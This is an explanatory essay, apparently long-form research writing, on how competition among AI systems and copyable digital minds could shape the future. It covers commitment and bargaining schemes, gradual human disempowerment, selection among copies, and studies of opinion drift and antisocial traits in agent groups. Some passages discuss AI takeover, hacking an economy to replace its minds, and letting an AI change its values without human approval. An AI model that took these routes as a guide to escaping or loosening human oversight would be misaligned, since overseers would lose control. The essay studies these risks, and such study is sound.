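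Their solution is to let each side reveal its secrets only if the other has committed to reveal its own and to keep the agreed settlement. They proved that rational players can then reach any efficient outcome that leaves each of them at least as well off as if the others had set out to punish it. An outcome is efficient if nobody could be made better off without making somebody else worse off. In practice, two AIs might put copies of themselves in a sealed computer, where the copies would read each other's code and report only what both sides had agreed to share. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the computer would delete everything in it.

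No current institution or AI system has these abilities, as DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledged. An AI would have to prove that the code it shows is the code it runs, and AIs trained separately by different developers might not understand one another's commitments. More limited proofs may come sooner. Assadi suggested that cryptography might one day allow the United States to prove it could strike back after a nuclear attack without revealing how.

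### Making a clash less costly

Most remedies require rivals to agree on a fair deal. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) looked for changes to a game that would leave every player better off, however the original game would have gone. Players can accept such a change, called a safe Pareto improvement, even if they disagree about who would have won.

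Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) found a safe Pareto improvement for the game in the table in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*. Suppose B can also concede outright, which gives A 8 and B nothing. B would never do this without payment, because yielding always gives it more. But conceding produces the highest total, 8, and A can pay B part of it. The two powers agree to play a copy of the game with tokens and let the result decide what they do. If A's token stands firm and B's yields, B concedes and A pays it 3, which leaves them with 5 and 3. If both tokens stand firm, the powers draw lots. They really clash with a probability of five in twelve and otherwise both yield, so each can expect −2 instead of −9.

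| | B's token yields | B's token stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| A's token yields | 4, 4 | 3, 5 |
| A's token stands firm | 5, 3 | −2, −2 |

Every payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so each side has the same reasons to stand firm or yield as before and should play the same way. Neither side ends up worse off, whatever the two would have done in the original game.

Other versions of the idea need no side payments. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) proposes renegotiation, in which each AI keeps its original demands but accepts a less destructive way of fighting if the demands clash. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, one AI would set off a doomsday device if negotiations failed. With renegotiation, both AIs would still try to seize power, but without the device. An AI could also adopt a surrogate goal,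 something it doesn't really value, and take threats against that goal as seriously as any others. A blackmailer will prefer to threaten the surrogate goal if doing so is slightly easier, and nothing important is lost if it carries out the threat. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that a rival can check afterwards without reading the AI's code, such as a promise never to take certain actions.

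A remedy that makes everyone better off may still fail because the parties prefer different versions of it. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* partly solves this with a special class of renegotiation programs. A remedy that makes conflict less harmful might also encourage each side to demand more, much as insurance can make people careless, and rivals who expected this would reject it.

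The Center's researchers expect advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but they worry that people or early AI systems might rule them out by mistake. For example, developers trying to keep an AI under control might forbid it to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then wiped out humanity, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal, because nobody would be left to approve it. The developers could avoid this by letting the AI adopt one without approval when it has no way to ask for it.

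## How farming spread without anyone choosing it

Rivals who avoid war can still push one another into a way of life that none of them wants. Assadi's main historical example is the spread of farming. Farmers got more food from a piece of land than hunter-gatherers did, so their communities grew larger. When the two fought over land, the farmers usually won because they had more people. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, start farming or die. After thousands of years nearly everyone was a farmer, although early farmers were worse fed and sicker than hunter-gatherers. The writer Jared Diamond called farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi replied that it wasn't really a mistake, since nobody had chosen it.

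Farming can replace foraging through a small but lasting advantage in population growth. If farmers start as 1% of a region's people and their numbers grow just 0.1% a year faster than the foragers', they become the majority after about 4,600 years, however unpleasant farming is. Poor health need not prevent this faster growth, because, as *The Elevated Susceptibility to Diabetes in India* explains, women in settled communities have children closer together. In India, food production began to replace foraging about 8,000 years ago. It became the main way of life in the fertile north by about 4,000 years ago, and took longer in the south.

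### What the skeletons show

Malnutrition and illness in childhood can stunt growth, so archaeologists use height as a rough measure of living conditions. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a systematic review that found falling height in 14 analyses of populations from Europe, Africa, Asia and the Americas. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* attributes the decline to famines, a narrower diet and infections that spread in permanent settlements. Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016), in *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, studied 407 skeletons from Central and Southeast Europe and found that growth suffered after farming arrived and took about 6,000 years to recover.

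Early farmers were usually less healthy than foragers, but not everywhere. In some regions people stayed the same height or grew taller, and in others they gained a little height at first and lost it later. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* cites a growing body of research finding that foragers and farmers in many regions differed less in size, diet and infectious disease than archaeologists once thought. Evidence about work is also mixed. According to *Contemporary small-scale subsistence populations offer unique insights into human musculoskeletal health*, the Agta of the Philippines, who both forage and farm, have less leisure the more they farm, but activity levels vary widely among foragers and among farmers.

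Skeletons also can't show why people became farmers. Where foragers took up farming because they liked it better, its spread was a choice. Assadi called competition over territory "at least a plausible interpretation" of the genetic evidence. In the Hear This Idea interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, he admitted that nobody left memoirs saying they hadn't wanted to farm. His argument requires only that many communities could not have kept their old way of life even if they had wanted to, not that every community was forced into farming.

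### What makes a future evolutionary

Assadi defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition pushes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The definition depends on what the most powerful actors would have chosen beforehand, so people who have come to love endless work might be happy with it without anyone having chosen it. The definition excludes compromises that leave everyone partly dissatisfied, as well as worlds with elections and markets that people set up on purpose.

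Competition could lead to such a future in two ways. First, it could reach a stable equilibrium. If technology eventually stops changing, the same practices will keep winning, and anyone who gives them up alone will lose out. Everybody might dislike the result and still be unable to leave it. Second, competition could change what actors value, either by altering their goals or by replacing them with actors who have different goals. If somebody later ends the competition, the values of the people or machines who then choose the future will already have changed.

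These two mechanisms have different implications for whether the AI transition is a unique turning point. People stuck in an equilibrium they dislike always have a reason to escape it, so a later generation that learned to cooperate could do as much as the generation that lived through the transition. But when competition changes values, fewer and fewer actors want to restore the old ones, so earlier generations have more influence over the outcome than later ones.

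### Three conditions that could prevent it

Assadi argued that an evolutionary future could be avoided under any of three conditions. One is a world government, which could ban practices that bring an advantage but that nobody wants. Such a government might form without conquest. The economist Robin Hanson suggested that national elites could gradually merge into a single global elite that acts like a government, and countries with very different cultures already regulate human cloning in similar ways. A world government could also come from a movement that does not exist yet. Someone in the year 600 predicting who would soon rule the Middle East and North Africa would have thought of the Persian and Byzantine empires and missed the rise of Islam.

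Strong multilateral coordination could achieve the same result without a government. Countries agreed to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, though no authority could force them to. Jon Hovi and colleagues proposed that parties to environmental treaties deposit large sums in advance and lose them if they cheat, and Assadi thought this could work for peace treaties too. Treaties enforced by AI systems would be a more powerful version of this idea. Cooperation would also be easier if people's values converged, which might happen if some political disagreements are really about facts that better evidence could settle.

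The last condition is a strong defensive advantage, which would let communities ignore their competitors. Some of the Andaman Islanders in the Indian Ocean still live by hunting and gathering, probably because farmers could not reach them until ships improved. Settlers in distant star systems might be similarly safe. A group whose values put it at a competitive disadvantage might compete hard for a while and live by those values once it was safe, if it was willing to put off enjoying its wealth.

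Assadi combined the three conditions into a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

If the three probabilities are 60%, 50% and 50%, the bound is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 15%. It is a lower bound because competition might continue even under a world government. The 15% is conditional on humanity surviving and keeping control of AI for long enough. If there is a 20% chance that humanity doesn't, the bound falls to 12%.

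Assadi gave no probabilities of his own. He wanted to show that nobody can dismiss an evolutionary future without being very confident about how the world will develop. In fact, moderate confidence is enough, since somebody who is 80% sure of each condition gets a bound of 0.8%. But the conditions are not independent. If countries have failed to form a world government, they may well be bad at cooperating in general, so it is reasonable to be less confident about the second condition than about the first. With 80% confidence in a world government and 50% in each of the others, the bound is 5%.

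The calculation also assumes that an evolutionary future is certain if all three conditions are absent. If it is only 50% likely in that case, the bound falls from 15% to 7.5%. Each condition also has to last, since competition would resume if it lapsed. The transition would be a turning point if it was the only time people could establish one of the three conditions permanently.

### When governments and firms no longer need people

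Farming spread because it helped communities compete, and replacing people with AI might help firms and states compete too. In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues described how this could lead people to lose control without any AI trying to seize power, a process they called gradual disempowerment. They start from the premise that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because these systems depend on people.

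Firms pay wages because they need workers, and they make things that people want because workers spend those wages. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, work and fight, and they have reason to fear strikes and revolts. Culture also depends on people, because a belief that leads its followers to starve or stop working tends to disappear with them. If AI can do all this work, firms will need fewer human workers and customers, governments can fund themselves by taxing machines, and harmful beliefs can spread without making a society less productive.

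Each change could speed up the others. Companies run by AI could spend their profits on lobbying for looser rules, and a government that relied on those companies for revenue would have a reason to agree. Media produced by AI could persuade voters that handing over more decisions was sensible. People might keep their votes and property rights but find it harder and harder to change anything with them.

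The process may start before AI replaces anyone completely. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which studied how people use AI assistants, argues that workers will probably compete against teams of people and AI before they compete against AI alone. If those teams' work reflects human values less well but does better in the market, important work will drift away from those values while people are still doing part of it.

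Countries that depend on oil revenue offer a partial precedent, since their governments depend less on their citizens' work. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their governments have no incentive to look after them. It proposes taxing the use of AI before other governments lose that incentive. The claim is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which spend heavily on their citizens but give them little say in how the country is run. Norway has oil and a healthy democracy, but it was a democracy before it found the oil. These cases suggest that people whose work is no longer needed may lose political influence without becoming poor, especially if their institutions were already weak.

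### Who would lose power

Some critics expect power to end up with a few people rather than with AI. Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, pointed out that people own the companies and machines, so they would keep receiving the profits when human wages disappeared. If AIs earned wages, competition among copies could push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax any surplus. Many people own very little, so the result would be extreme inequality, but some people would still be in charge.

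He also doubted that the leaders of the United States, China and the top AI companies would let themselves lose control. There would be only a few dozen of them, and if their AI systems were aligned, they could ask those systems for honest advice about where events were heading. Ordinary people would also have time to react, because the process would be slow. He guessed that everyone losing power despite aligned AI was about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

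In a comment under the post, Kulveit replied that formal control does not always bring real control. British officials have collected customs in the monarch's name since about the thirteenth century. The monarch once had a large say in how the money was raised and spent but now has almost none. Similarly, AI systems might serve a ministry or a company instead of the person at its head. Kulveit added that shareholders need a government that protects their property, and that culture shapes what consumers want, so spending power does not guarantee cultural influence. Another commenter objected that kings did not lose power peacefully. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, and later British kings gave way partly because they knew this. The history of monarchy then looks more like a violent AI takeover, followed by surrenders, than a gradual loss of influence.

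Davidson also tried to make the scenario as convincing as he could. In his version, about twenty companies and several groups of countries develop AI systems that don't seek power but do pursue some worthless goals of their own. People who use these systems get ahead of those who don't, and they come to think that the AIs deserve a share of the world's resources. They avoid honest AIs, which tell them things they don't want to hear. In the end, anyone who wants to compete has to use systems that spend more than 99% of what they control on themselves. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely. One reason is that culture often changes because older generations die, and advanced medicine might keep them alive.

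The pressure to abandon people would depend on how much it cost to support them. Suppose a state invests everything it doesn't spend on its citizens, and investing everything would make its economy grow 20% a year. A state that spends 10% of its output on citizens grows 18% a year, and after 40 years a rival that spends nothing on them is almost twice as rich. But in a vastly richer world, a comfortable life for everyone might cost only 0.1% of output. The rival would then be less than 1% richer after 40 years. Sharing decisions with people could slow growth much more than supporting them would, because AI systems would have to wait for human approval. Competition may therefore threaten people's influence more than their comfort.

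Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, made a different criticism, arguing that the scenario treats technology as the driving force and includes only feedback that makes matters worse, whereas real societies notice what is happening to them, organise and fight back. He drew on the historian Alex Roland's idea that technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. In an earlier reply to this metaphor, the AI governance researcher Allan Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that military and economic competition forces us through the door, because a group that refuses a useful technology eventually comes under pressure from groups that adopt it.

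Both points have some force. Jedlička is probably right that people would not lose their influence quietly, but resistance often works because the people resisting are needed, and a general strike would not threaten an economy that runs without workers. Resistance is therefore more likely to succeed early in the transition, while refusing to work can still do damage, which makes that period unusually important.

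### How strong the pressure is

If competition decided everything, many familiar practices would have disappeared. Countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although it is generally safer and could give them more energy. Some constitutions and many religious customs have lasted for centuries without any obvious advantage over their rivals. Assadi accepted such examples but gave two reasons to think competition is only temporarily weak.

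One reason is that economies now grow much faster than populations, so most people live well above subsistence and can afford to do things that don't help them compete. Hanson calls this period the "dreamtime". It could end if economic growth slowed, and in the interview Assadi argued that growth must eventually slow, because the laws of physics probably allow a best possible method for most tasks, which technology can approach but not surpass. If the population kept growing, people would become poor again. He admitted that this was open to debate, although digital minds could make continued population growth easier because they can copy themselves.

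The other reason is that technology changes too quickly for competition to spread practices with small advantages. A practice that gives its users an advantage of 0.1% a year may need thousands of years to take over, as in the farming example. If new inventions change what is advantageous every 50 years, users who started as 1% of the population will be only about 1.05% of it when the advantage disappears. But with an advantage of 20% a year, the same minority would become the majority in about 25 years, and replacing human workers with AI could bring an advantage of that size.

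During the transition, competition would probably spread only practices with large advantages. Smaller advantages would start to matter once technology changed more slowly, possibly long after the transition. The end of rapid invention might therefore not make the world as safe as hoped. States would have less reason to fight preventive wars, but competition would have more time to change how they live and what they value.

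### When value erosion would be an existential catastrophe

Competition makes AI developers cut corners on safety when safety slows them down. Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, observed that the same thing can happen to anything people care about if caring about it makes them less competitive, and called this value erosion. His present-day examples were privacy, relative equality and markets without monopolies. In the long run, countries, companies or AIs with bad values might spread and make those values permanent.

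A future that nobody chose is not necessarily bad. Farming left most people worse off for thousands of years, but it also made cities, writing and modern medicine possible, and nobody chose those outcomes. Assadi pointed out that the present world contains many good things even though competition shaped much of it. What helps an actor win can also make the world better. Trust and honesty, for instance, can help a society both prosper and live well.

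Value erosion is an existential catastrophe only if the loss is both drastic and permanent, though the future need not be worthless. Assadi argued that the best possible future could be many times better than a merely good one, so even a fairly pleasant evolutionary future could be a catastrophe. But by that standard, most futures that people chose deliberately would be catastrophes too. To measure the harm done by competition, it is better to compare an evolutionary future with what people would probably have achieved without competition. If they would have achieved a future with a value of 100, ending up with 60 would be a serious loss but hardly a drastic one, while ending up with 5 would be drastic.

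*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats permanence as a separate condition, counting people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way of getting it back. Depending on AI need not lead to permanent disempowerment. A bad equilibrium might last for centuries and still be reversible if the people in it could learn to cooperate. Changes in values are more likely to be permanent, because those whose values have changed may see no reason to reverse them.

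Value erosion may also be hard to prevent. Assadi suggested measuring its tractability by how much its probability would fall if people made their best reasonable effort. If competition shapes history far more than decisions do, deciding to prevent value erosion may achieve little. The most direct remedy, a world government, would also be risky, because the economist Bryan Caplan argued that a totalitarian one could be unusually stable. Its rulers would see no freer country to compare themselves with, and they could forbid every change that threatened them because they would have no rivals to fall behind.

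## An economy of copyable digital minds

Farming took thousands of years to replace foraging partly because people reproduce slowly. A couple can have about one child a year, and the child needs well over a decade to grow up. Digital minds don't have these limits, because a computer can copy one like any other file, and the copy can start work at once with all the skills of the original. Competition among such minds could therefore change who exists, and what they value, within a few years.

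### Wages near the cost of a computer

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) considers what the economy would look like if the first cheap human-level AI were a brain emulation, or "em". Engineers would make an em by scanning a person's brain and running a computer model of its connections, and the em would have that person's memories, skills and habits. Hanson mostly assumed competitive markets with little regulation and applied standard economics.

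Suppose an em lawyer earns $50 an hour and runs on a computer that rents for $1 an hour. Each extra copy makes a profit of $49 an hour, so somebody will make more copies. The new lawyers push fees down and the demand for computers pushes rents up, until the fee barely covers the rent. According to Gizmodo's *What Will Life Be Like When Digital Brains Outnumber Humans?*, Hanson expects a wage to cover the hardware, each copy's share of the cost of training, and whatever extra it takes to make two good ems compete for the job. If training costs $1 million and each of 10,000 copies works for 1,000 hours, training adds only 10 cents an hour to the wage. Rare talent would earn almost nothing extra, since one talented em could be copied to fill every vacancy.

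Hanson calls the copies of one person a clan. He expects the 1,000 most productive clans to earn most of the wages, and their members to be as exceptional as today's heads of state and Olympic champions. Most copies would exist for a single short task and then end or retire. The economy would double every few weeks. Humans could no longer earn a living by working, but those who owned investments would quickly get rich, even as their share of the world's wealth shrank.

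The economist Bryan Caplan, reviewing Hanson's book for Econlib (2016), asked why employers would not simply copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with little personal life. He thought this would make most of the book's details wrong. By the same reasoning, selection might not need many generations, because employers could do most of it by choosing whom to copy.

AI has since advanced mainly through models trained on data, so emulations are unlikely to come first. The argument about wages doesn't depend on brain scans, because any AI worker can be copied. But an AI that isn't based on a person may not start with human values, so more depends on the values its designers give it.

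### How copying speeds up selection

Suppose two types of mind compete, and one grows slightly faster than the other. In each period, the ratio of the faster type to the slower one is multiplied by (1 + a)/(1 + b), where a and b are their growth rates. To go from 1% to 99% of the population, the faster type must raise this ratio from 1:99 to 99:1, a 9,801-fold increase. The number of periods it needs is

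t = ln 9,801 / ln[(1 + a)/(1 + b)]

| Faster type | Slower type | Time to go from 1% to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 9% a year | about 1,000 years |
| 100% a month | 90% a month | about 15 years |
| 100% a week | 90% a week | about 3.4 years |

In every row, the slower type grows nine-tenths as fast as its rival. The slower type might be a mind that spends a tenth of its income on music or friends and the rest on making copies, while its rival spends everything on copies. A taste for music could last for centuries at human rates of growth, but at the rates that copying allows, it could almost disappear within the lifetimes of the people who designed the first copies.

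At the monthly rates, the faster type would become the majority in about 22 years even if it began as one mind in a million.

No population could double every month for 15 years, because it would grow by a factor of about 10<sup>54</sup>, and the Earth contains only about 10<sup>50</sup> atoms. Minds would soon fill all the available computers. Selection would continue, because a type that earned slightly more could outbid the others whenever a computer came up for rent. With wages near the cost of running a mind, those that were outbid could not afford to run.

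### What competition could remove

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom 2004) describes two ways such selection could go wrong. In one, minds start paying specialised programs to do their arithmetic, then their writing and finally their decisions. More efficient rivals gradually replace any mind that insists on doing these things itself. The most efficient arrangement might be a network of specialised programs that contains no whole mind, in which case there would be enormous wealth but nobody conscious to enjoy it.

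In the other scenario, the workers remain conscious but do only drab, repetitive work. Humour, love, games and art helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but they may not help a digital mind pay its rent.

Bostrom gave reasons to doubt that play and art would survive as signals. A peacock's tail shows that its owner is healthy enough to grow and carry it, and people show off in similar ways. But much of this display serves to attract mates, and digital minds can reproduce without them. They might also prove their qualities more easily by letting an auditor inspect them, much as a lender today looks at bank statements and ignores expensive watches. Any signals that did survive might not be worth having. Chiefs of the Kwakiutl, a people of the Pacific Northwest, for example, competed by publicly destroying their own wealth.

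The loss would be enormous even if minds that valued play survived. If their numbers stayed the same while other minds multiplied, the others would use up nearly all the resources that could have supported good lives.

Bostrom wanted to undermine the belief that evolution will keep producing better things because it has done so before, and he did not predict either outcome. Hanson thought that brain emulations might care less about art, sex or raising children, but would be unlikely to lose any major human capacity, because brains are too complex for anyone to rearrange much. This complexity protects AI systems less than it protects emulations, because designers can build AI systems without such capacities.

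### Copies that would die for the group

Competition might also reward minds that don't care about their own survival. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, defined a superorganism as a group of related emulations ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. He thought such groups would be much more productive than minds that wanted to live.

People work badly when they are tired, bored or distracted. The owner of an emulation could save its state at its most alert, run a copy for an hour, delete that copy and start another from the saved state. Shulman thought this might multiply output several times. A group could also try thousands of teaching methods on thousands of copies, keep the best student and delete the others. A mind that wanted to go on living would try to escape, but one that saw deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening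 would accept it. More than a third of the philosophers in a survey Shulman cited thought a person would survive a teleporter that destroyed the body and built an identical one elsewhere. In a seminar that year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he applied the argument to intelligent software in general.

Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that copies could get most of these benefits through contracts and property rights. An em could agree before being copied that the copy would end when it no longer earned enough to support itself. Sharing values also has drawbacks. If a clan keeps replacing its workers with the same saved state, it loses what they learned on the job, and if it lets them learn, their values may diverge. Evolution has produced strong loyalty within organisms and small groups but much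 less within species or nations. Hanson concluded that copying might make the groups that share values somewhat larger, without making any of them as large as civilisation.

His reply is convincing for ordinary business, where an employer needs a worker to keep a contract but does not need its devotion. It is less convincing for war, where contracts between the two sides are hard to enforce and a soldier's willingness to die matters a great deal.

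### Votes, armies and a faster clock

Many agreements rest on the assumption that populations change slowly. If one digital mind and its copies doubled in number every week and each had a vote, they would outnumber an electorate of ten million within 24 weeks. Rapid copying could dilute payments to citizens in the same way. A budget of $80 trillion a year would give eight billion people $10,000 each. If eight billion digital minds had an equal claim and their number doubled every month, each share would fall below $10 within ten months.

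Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, proposed that minds share their votes with any copies they make, and that governments limit copying by quota or require a deposit large enough to support each new mind. They argued that these rules need not discriminate against digital minds, since we would surely restrict human reproduction too if people could produce a baby every few minutes. They also suggested that almost everyone could be satisfied if 99.99% of resources went to digital minds that get enormous happiness from very little, and 0.01% went to humanity. If the economy were a million times larger than today's, that 0.01% would be a hundred times current world output.

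Rivals would find such a division hard to keep. If shares depend on population, each side has a reason to multiply. If shares are fixed, the members of a fast-growing clan get poorer and have more reason to demand a new division, and by then they may be numerous enough to force one. Suppose two equal clans grow by 100% and 90% a month, and a clan's chance of winning a war equals its share of their combined population. The faster clan's chance rises from 50% to 80% in 27 months, the same rise that made a preventive war worth fighting in the earlier example of two states. With the same numbers, the slower clan would prefer war if it looked more than about 36 years ahead, which is not long for a mind that doesn't age.

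Copying would also make the loss of inhabitants less of a deterrent to war. Shulman imagined a power that could destroy its rival with a first strike but would lose 90% of its own inhabitants. Ordinary people would see that as a disaster, but a superorganism might regard it as routine staff replacement. If its numbers doubled every month, it would recover in less than four months. It would still have to rebuild its computers, so an enemy could deter it by threatening hardware instead of lives. But Bostrom and Shulman pointed out in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023) that an attacker might be able to take over an entire economy without destroying any hardware, by hacking a country's computers and replacing the minds on them with its own.

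The same abilities could help keep the peace. Shulman suggested that rival clans form joint teams of treaty inspectors who would regularly return to an earlier saved state, forgetting any secrets they had seen. He also thought that a government could staff its army and police with billions of copies of one loyal mind and keep replacing them before their views changed. Such forces could protect a democratic constitution or a permanent tyranny equally well.

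Digital minds could also live much faster than people. In MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, he said that ems would typically run at 1,000 times human speed, which would give them a thousand years of experience in each calendar year. Bostrom and Shulman warned that if wars and revolutions kept their historical frequency on this faster timescale, nobody could expect to live out a normal human lifespan in peace. The earlier assumptions were a 0.5% yearly chance of a great-power war, with one such war in a thousand being existential. If those rates applied to years as the minds experience them, there would be about five great-power wars per calendar year, and the existential hazard per calendar century would rise from 0.05% to about 39%.

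This probably overstates the danger, because factories and missiles don't speed up when the minds in charge of them do. Faster minds also wouldn't necessarily make the future less valuable. If what matters is how much life minds experience, each calendar century would contain a thousand times as much of it, and the risk per century of experience would still be 0.05%. People still living at human speed would lose the most, because they would see hundreds of wars in a lifetime.

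### Whether competition could produce values like ours

Humans also evolved through competition. *When Does Competition Lead to Recognisable Values?* (Millidge, 2025), a published talk, argues that intense competition does not always destroy variety or kindness. Plankton compete fiercely for the same sunlight and nutrients, yet no single species has taken over the ocean. When a species becomes common, others evolve to exploit it, and its success creates niches for them. The same could happen among digital minds. If the type that grows 100% a month lost its advantage as it spread, and grew no faster than its rival once it reached 60% of the population, the rival would keep the other 40%.

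Millidge also argued that many of our values exist because cooperation helps groups compete. Affection makes us useful to one another, anger makes cheating costly, and curiosity and play help us learn. Other animals have similar drives, which suggests that these drives can evolve repeatedly, and a society of AIs might develop its own versions. AIs might be better at cooperating than we are, since they could remember every past betrayal, read one another's thoughts and send copies of themselves on missions, whereas a king had to send a general who might rebel. A coalition of minds would also have to offer values that new members could accept. If most AIs shared human values, they would have good reason to unite against the few that didn't.

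These arguments depend on conditions that Millidge listed. Many agents must have roughly equal power, gain from trading with each other, meet repeatedly and remember how others behaved. They must also be unable to calculate exactly when betrayal would benefit them, because this limit makes simple rules such as "do not steal" useful. Some digital minds might not meet these conditions. A clan with billions of members might have no equals in power, and minds that can calculate the best moment to betray a partner might not need loyalty.

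Readers of the talk on LessWrong raised a more basic objection, that someone who cooperates only while it benefits them is not a friend, even if they behave like one for years. They argued that a world containing only companies would be worthless, even though companies build reputations and keep agreements. They added that machines could cooperate with one another and leave people out, as people have mostly done with other animals. In reply, a defender of the talk accepted that cooperation need not include humans and claimed only that competition can sometimes produce good things.

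Good values might also survive because minds that hold them compete as hard as anyone else. *The Future of Darwinism* (Tomasik, 2013) quotes an argument by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that natural selection favours patience rather than selfishness. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people has as much reason to gather resources now as someone who wants to fill it with copies of themselves. But Tomasik doubts that patient altruists would beat selfish rivals who also plan ahead, especially if those rivals expected to live for billions of years. Such altruists would benefit only if competition eventually ended or eased, as would the groups in Assadi's argument that compete hard until they are safe.

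Bostrom noted that a war among digital minds could put some lovers of leisure on the same side as workaholics. Coalitions would bid for allies, and if minds could commit themselves permanently, some lovers of leisure might join the eventual winners on terms that protected them forever. He thought this a wasteful and risky way to reach a peace that the parties could have agreed on at the start.

### Whether design can escape selection

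Evolution works on accidental variation, whereas developers choose an AI's goals, however imperfectly, and can then copy them exactly. If every mind were a perfect copy of a few good originals, there would be no bad variants to select. Bostrom agreed that error-checking could prevent random changes, but he thought new values could still arise when minds learned, improved themselves or combined their parts. He also thought some people alive today would gladly give up leisure and make as many copies of themselves as they could. Developers also compete with each other, so if customers prefer tireless workers, a company that builds minds with other interests may lose business to one that doesn't.

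Hanson doubts that planning can replace competition. In *Will Design Escape Selection?*, also on Overcoming Bias, he argued that competition among species, cultures, nations and firms explains the broad trends of history better than anyone's plans do. He also argued that people find it hard to coordinate to overturn the results of competition, and that the large institutions they build to do so tend to decay. He expected that a world government strong enough to control competition would probably forbid settling other stars, since distant settlers could escape its rule, and would then slowly decay and drag civilisation down with it. His evidence comes from institutions run by people, who age, die and change their minds, so a government run by exact copies might not decay in the same way.

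Hanson does not think a world shaped by competition has to be bad. Most people who ever lived earned only enough to survive, and ems could live on such wages without hunger, pain or illness and spend their leisure in beautiful virtual places. He expects most of them to find their lives worth living, partly because productive people tend to be happier. He asks readers to try to see the em world as its inhabitants would before rejecting it.

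The inhabitants' approval would be weak evidence that such an economy was good, however, because employers would copy the minds that accepted the work and stop copying those that objected. Bostrom and Shulman raised this problem, warning that one unusually compliant mind could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass. An economy of ems that enjoyed their work would be much better than an economy of unconscious programs, but it could still be an evolutionary future in Assadi's sense, since almost nobody would have chosen it beforehand.

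### What the outcome depends on

In a passage quoted by Econlib, Hanson says his argument about wages assumes that enough ems are willing to copy themselves and that they have not agreed to avoid competing. A limit on copying would keep wages higher, but the authorities would have to watch every computer capable of running a mind. Minimum wages could have the same effect in one country, but employers could move the work to another.

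Without such limits, computers would eventually become scarce, however many there were. If the population doubled every month, a million times as many computers would postpone scarcity by only 20 months. Computers would stay plentiful only if most minds didn't want to multiply, as is now true of people in rich countries.

Selection also requires differences in values, but very few would be enough to start it, since the copies of even one mind in a million could become the majority. So even if most designers choose good values and copy them faithfully, they also have to stop or outcompete the few who do otherwise.

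This is why Bostrom thought that only a singleton could control selection. It could tax minds that spent everything on copying and subsidise those with wider interests. In the monthly example, a 10% tax on the faster type's spending on copies would slow its growth from 100% to 90% a month and end its advantage. But if only one of two equally populous countries imposed the tax, and its whole population then grew at 90% a month, the other country would be 22 times as large after five years. Assadi discussed two alternatives to a world government, strong coordination and a strong defensive advantage. Either could also work if it arrived before the faster type had taken over.

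That deadline matters for the claim that the transition is unique. If copying is free, computers are scarce, values vary and no authority intervenes, selection could be nearly complete within a few decades, and later generations would inherit the values that had prevailed. Most of the influence would go to whoever could limit copying, or set up an authority that could, in the first years after copying became possible.

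## How goals and norms shift in groups of present-day AI agents

Researchers can already watch small groups of AI agents change, though nobody has yet built an economy of digital minds. An agent here is a language model that acts step by step under standing instructions, called its system prompt.

"Drift" can mean three different changes in a group of agents. Suppose that eight of ten agents are honest, and a month later only six are. Two honest agents may have become dishonest, which is change within an agent. Or two dishonest agents may have replaced two honest ones, which is change in the mix of agents. The group may also adopt a new rule, such as that lying to outsiders is acceptable, and the same ten agents then behave differently.

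AIs that guarded their own goals perfectly would prevent only change within each agent. They could still replace one another or settle on bad rules together. These kinds of change are easy to confuse. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that the average of what a population writes can shift without showing what caused the shift, and that the population researchers sample may itself have changed.

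### Agents that change their positions

Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026), in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, gave ten agents firm opinions for or against subsidies for electric cars. The agents discussed the subject for 20 rounds and filled in the same six-item questionnaire after each round. When agents answered without hearing from the others, every agent stayed on its original side with each of five models.

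Discussion affected some models more than others. Agents running on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash still split into two camps. GPT-5.6 Sol agents moved about twice as far from their starting opinions as they had alone, and 40% of Claude Opus 5 agents switched sides. GPT-4.1 was the oldest of the five models, so newer models do not always hold their opinions more firmly.

Changing one's mind in a discussion can be good, but the agents in each group were copies of one model, so they had no separate knowledge to share. In another version, where the panel held a mixture of opinions less firmly, the Claude Opus 5 agents came to agree almost completely even when they never heard from one another, probably because each drifted back towards the model's default view.

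In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026), agents with ordinary instructions showed more antisocial traits after playing competitive games, especially against malicious opponents. Reminding the agents of their instructions often made this worse.

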